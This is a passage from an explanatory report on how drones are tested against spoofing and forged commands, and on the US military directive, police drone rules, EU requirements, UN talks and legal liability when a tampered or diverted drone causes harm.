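The article also treats the satellite as one component that handles both navigation and communication, when these are separate satellite systems. It says that unencrypted links to the crew may leave Predators and Reapers more exposed to GPS spoofing. But encrypting those links would not stop a false navigation signal, so an owner who followed this reasoning could buy the wrong defence against spoofing.

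### Testing the ranking

Hired attackers can expose mistakes like these because they may try a route that the analysts left out. But their contract may forbid them to bribe an operator or break into a building, and they usually have weeks, while a foreign intelligence service may have years. If they fail, the owner needs to know what they were allowed to try.

It also matters where they work, because each kind of test can answer different questions:

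| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software responds to false data or orders, over many runs and without risk of a real crash | Whether real radios and sensors would let the attack through | PX4 followed a false position that researchers fed directly into its software |
| Hardware bench | Whether a real receiver, radio or autopilot accepts the attack | The effects of distance, wind, movement and an alert pilot | Marty's autopilot accepted forged orders from an attacker about 6 m away |
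| Flight trial | Whether the whole attack works on a moving aircraft | How often it would work elsewhere, since flights are few and conditions controlled | The Hornet Mini at White Sands moved in response to false signals, with a safety pilot standing by |

Analysts can also connect a real autopilot to a simulated world on a test bench, so that it runs as if it were flying. This tests the real computer in thousands of situations, but the sensor data are still artificial.

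Flight trials are the most realistic test, but they are a poor way to show that an attack rarely succeeds. If ten attempts to take over a drone all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%, by the usual statistical standard. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 370 failures in a row. A simulator might manage 370 runs overnight, but the result would apply only to the simulated drone and the programmed attack, not to an opponent who tried something else.

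Results from different laboratories are also hard to combine. Sharifi and colleagues report that there is no standard benchmark for how well small drones resist jamming, and that studies use different jammers, assumptions and measures. Two drones that each "resist 90% of attacks" may therefore have faced different attacks.

Testing every component would take too much work. *Risk driven Security Assessment of Quadcopter’s Flight Controller* describes a method for ArduPilot's multicopter software in which testers rank the components by risk and then attack the riskiest ones. This puts the effort where it is likely to be most useful, but if the ranking is wrong, the testers may never examine the component an intruder would use. Spending some of the time on low-ranked components could reveal such mistakes.

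## What do the rules for military and police drones require?

The Pentagon requires developers to protect armed drones against outside interference and to test that protection before troops use the drones. American police forces have no comparable federal duty. The main federal limits on the drones they buy concern where the drones are made, and a drone from an acceptable country can still accept forged commands.

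### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and attack targets on their own once activated, as well as the automatic functions of remotely piloted armed drones.

Designers must choose safeguards that match the harm that could result from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". This is broader than the wording of the 2012 version, which referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An enemy who shifts a drone's position estimate by 90 m has interfered with it, but a lawyer could argue that the operator never lost control, because the drone was still pursuing its original goal.

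The directive covers all four kinds of tampering, though not equally clearly:

| Kind of tampering | Where the directive covers it |
|---|---|
| False data | The definition of "failure" lists jamming, spoofing and decoys |
| Forged orders | The same definition lists enemy cyber-attacks |
| Altered software or models | It also lists infiltration of the supply chain, and designers must add anti-tamper mechanisms |
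| Misread instructions | Weapons that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing" |

The last row takes some interpretation, since the directive does not mention printed signs or injected text.

The directive requires a weapon to work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Testing must include repeated cyber tests, and the armed service that owns the weapon must arrange monitoring afterwards, in case new software or a new battlefield makes more tests necessary. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no pass mark, leaving a senior official to set minimum thresholds. Without a threshold, officials might settle for ten failed takeover attempts, which are too few to prove much.

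The directive requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level while keeping the weapon able to do its job. It explicitly does not require a weapon that never attacks. A drone that disarmed itself at every odd satellite reading would be very safe but would probably not meet this standard.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek its operator's input. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. But the directive does not require every weapon to have a link through which someone could recall it, and false position data can cause a weapon to attack outside the permitted area.

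The 2012 version barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft from choosing new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version omits that rule. Instead, it normally requires approval from three senior officials, before development and again before use, for any weapon with a mode in which it chooses its own targets. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

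A drone that flies to stored coordinates does not need the review, because a person has chosen the target. A drone that looks for any oil tank would need it, because under the directive, an operator who specifies only a general class of objects has not selected a target.

The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it would not cover a reconnaissance drone like the RQ-170. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, which might include an explosive drone on a fibre-optic cable.

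Before troops receive a weapon, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Quick reprogramming helps against new spoofing methods, but a fast update route also attracts intruders, so the anti-tamper and cybersecurity requirements have to cover it too.

### Does the 2023 version still apply?

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09.

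As of 4 December 2026, the 2023 text is the latest publicly known version, though the department may have quietly replaced it. Bloomberg journalists later revealed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* that the department had revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. That doctrine describes a future in which AI systems start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If that changes, a weapon's own resistance to tampering will matter more, because nobody will approve each action beforehand.

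A companion text, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that are at least as strict as those for other federal systems. US law counts equipment integral to a weapon as a national security system, so these requirements should apply to many military drones.

Outsiders can rarely check whether officials follow such rules. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey was about a separate set of guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage, so it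 does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09. The result is still a bad sign, because the directive relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of interference.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and another review before use.

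Article 36 does not mention tampering, and the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol says that a state need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon. But false navigation signals are common in parts of Ukraine, so a state that assumes clear signals when it reviews a weapon for use there has not considered the weapon's expected use.

The protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. Suppose a drone normally lands within 10 m of its target but misses by 50 km when jamming leaves it with only its inertial sensors. A reviewer might approve it for a front with little jamming and reject it for a route along a neutral border.

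Equipment for stopping hostile drones may also need a legal review. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memorandum to speed up approval of this equipment. Reviews of counter-drone weapons should now take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough time for a system that another service has already reviewed, but it is short for working out where a diverted drone is likely to come down.

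### The UN talks

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Since 2014, governments have discussed rules specifically for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

The treaty's latest review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that member countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Members decide by consensus, so any one of those three could have blocked a binding treaty.

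An earlier text from these talks does mention hacking and spoofing. The member states adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, according to a paper from the Center for a New American Security, an American think-tank (CNAS (2021)). Under one of them, states should consider "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" when they develop or acquire such weapons. The principles are not binding, and a state could satisfy this one by considering the risk without acting on it.

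Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the 2026 conference. Press accounts of those elements do not mention hacking or spoofing, so it is unclear whether the 2019 wording remains. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. A drone that an enemy can easily divert might count as one, but only if the experts define "unpredictable" to include behaviour under attack.

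### Rules on where a police drone comes from

Directive 3000.09 does not bind the police. When it came out in 2023, the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Most police drones are unarmed, so purchasing rules affect them more than weapons policy does.

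The American Security Drone Act of 2023 bars federal agencies from buying drones from makers based in China or under its government's influence, with some exceptions. Since 22 December 2025 it has also restricted the use of federal money for these drones, which affects local police forces that depend on grants. A force can still buy them with its own money unless state law forbids it.

On the same day in December, the Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made drones and their critical components on its list of security risks. The commission has to authorise most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, and new models on the list cannot get that authorisation. Owners may keep flying the drones they have, and shops may keep selling models that the commission had already authorised. In January 2026 the commission exempted drones on a Pentagon list of vetted models,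 and drones with enough American content, until 1 January 2027.

The best argument for judging a drone by its origin is that the maker signs the updates and so keeps some power over the drone after the sale. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and an inspector who finds nothing wrong today cannot rule out a harmful update next year. A country that imports nearly all its police drones could also lose its supply in a crisis.

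But a drone's origin reveals little about whether a stranger can take it over:

| Danger | Ban on foreign-made drones | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign maker sends a harmful update | Keeps that maker's new drones out | Help only if somebody independent checks the updates |
| An outsider forges an order | No effect | An authenticated link blocks it |
| An outsider sends false satellite signals | No effect | An independent position sensor can expose them |
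| A thief steals an American maker's signing key | No effect | Can limit the damage if the maker can replace the key quickly |

An American company could build a drone around PX4, leave message signing off and still satisfy a rule on origin. Price is another objection, because a small force that cannot afford an approved model may have to manage without one. The commission's decision also covered drones from allied countries, where the argument about Chinese law does not apply. The exemption for vetted models reduces this problem because it depends on an assessment of the actual drone.

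Banning drones by country of origin makes the most sense for those that film sensitive places, where the owner has to worry about the maker itself, but it is a poor substitute for an authenticated link.

### Rules on how secure a drone has to be

American guidance on drones' security properties is voluntary. In January 2024 CISA and the FBI advised organisations that use Chinese-made drones to, among other things, keep the drone's equipment on a separate network and take care over software updates. Owners of American-made drones would benefit from the same precautions.

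Under a 2019 European Union regulation, a class C2 drone, which weighs less than 4 kg and may fly fairly close to people, must have a data link protected against unauthorised access to its command and control functions. If the link fails, the drone must have a reliable and predictable way to restore the link or end the flight. Both requirements apply wherever the maker is based, but drones on a cable are exempt.

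An unencrypted, unauthenticated link like the one Rodday found on a police drone would very likely break that rule. The rule covers only the link, so a C2 drone could still follow false satellite signals. EU aviation law leaves the regulation of police flights to national governments. A police force that buys an ordinary C2 drone gets the protected link, but a model built specially for the police may not need one.

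Many drones also have flight restrictions, such as no-fly zones around airports, which manufacturers typically load before sale. The police may need to add a zone at short notice, such as when a large crowd gathers. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* finds few ways to enforce such a zone if the user ignores it or an attacker has compromised the drone. In either case, the police may want to take over the drone.

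### When the police may take over a drone

Taking control of someone else's drone in the United States may break federal laws on hacking, radio interference and aircraft safety. Until late 2025, Congress had exempted only a few federal departments from these laws. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence law that Trump signed on 18 December 2025, extended counter-drone powers to state and local police. Officers need training and certification first, and may use only approved equipment against a credible threat.

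These powers include seizing control of a drone and destroying it. The armed forces have similar powers under section 130i of title 10 of the US Code. Hegseth's September memorandum left those unchanged, according to *United States*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the official announcement.

Training matters because an officer who takes over a drone shares responsibility for what happens next. If the officer lands a suspicious drone beside a queue of people and it explodes, the original pilot is to blame for the explosives, but the officer is responsible for where it landed.

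### Who is responsible if a diverted drone kills?

If an intruder diverts a police drone and it kills a passer-by, the case against the intruder is the simplest, provided that somebody can identify them. If the intruder worked for a foreign government, that government is responsible too.

American negligence law limits the police force's ability to blame the death on a criminal. A third party's crime generally does not protect an owner whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. Leaving message signing off is careless because somebody might forge an order.

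The victim's family would still have to show that signing would have prevented the death. Signing would not have stopped an intruder who sent false satellite signals, so in that case the family would have to argue that the drone needed an independent position sensor. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the intruder changed the drone's goal or gave it false data. Some public bodies also have legal immunity for certain decisions, which could defeat the claim even if the force was careless.

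The maker is often in the best position to prevent the attack, since it can switch authentication on before the sale. It might argue that the owner switched it off, or that no product withstands every attack. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules strengthen the victim's case. Courts must take relevant cybersecurity requirements into account, and a maker whose product was defective cannot reduce its liability to the victim on the grounds that an intruder also contributed to the harm.

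Makers of American military equipment have more protection from liability. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a maker can avoid liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew of. A maker who knew about an unprotected link and didn't disclose it could not use this defense.

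### Does foreseeable tampering create a duty of precaution?

The law of war requires commanders to take the risk of tampering into account, though the duty has limits. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify their target, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. A commander who knows that the enemy falsifies satellite signals along a drone's route must plan for that.

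Commanders can object that the enemy creates the danger and that a strict duty would reward the enemy for it. The word "feasible" leaves room for this objection because what is feasible depends partly on military needs.

In an invented example, 100 armed drones fly past a neutral border, and false signals send four of them across it with live weapons. A second position check would disarm three of the four, but would also wrongly disarm some of the other 96. If it wrongly disarmed five, refusing to install it would be hard to defend. If it wrongly disarmed 60, a commander could reasonably call the check impractical, but would then have to consider another route or another weapon. The law sets no threshold for how many lost strikes are too many.

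The duty also grows with experience. A commander might honestly say that nobody expected the first stray drone, but that claim is much less convincing after the tenth.

### A spoofed drone strikes a neutral country

Country A launches an armed drone at a port in country B. B broadcasts false satellite positions, and the drone hits a block of flats in neutral country C. The responsibility depends on what B intended and what A could have prevented:

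| What B did | The case against B | The case against A |
|---|---|---|
| Steered the drone to the flats | Very strong, because B used A's weapon to attack civilians | Depends on whether A neglected a feasible precaution |
| Pushed the drone away without choosing where it would land | Depends on whether B knew that it was endangering C | Stronger if A knew about the spoofing and flew close to C |
| Did not interfere | None | Strong, because A's own weapon went astray |

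In the middle case, B could argue that it has a right to protect its port and that shooting the drone down would also have scattered debris. C could answer that B had safer means, or that B had already seen several drones fall in C and changed nothing.

The law of neutrality makes C's territory inviolable, so on a strict view A broke the law when its drone crossed the border, whatever the cause. A would probably plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply. A storm that drives an aircraft over a border is a standard example. But under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use this excuse if it brought about the situation or accepted the risk of it. If A sent the drone along C's border despite months of known spoofing, C could argue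 that A had accepted that risk.

The United States faced a similar claim, with no spoofing involved, after American bombers lost their way on 1 April 1944 and attacked Schaffhausen in neutral Switzerland, killing 40 people. It apologised and paid compensation. Governments also pay to preserve good relations, so the case does not prove that a state is liable for every navigation error, but it would give C a useful precedent.

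C could bring claims against both A and B, though it could not recover more than its total loss. It would need evidence of what happened inside the drone. Directive 3000.09 requires American weapons to use technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, notes that this requirement was new. Records sent before the impact could show that the drone's satellite position disagreed with its other sensors. They could also show that A's software detected the disagreement and continued the attack, which would help C's case more than A's.
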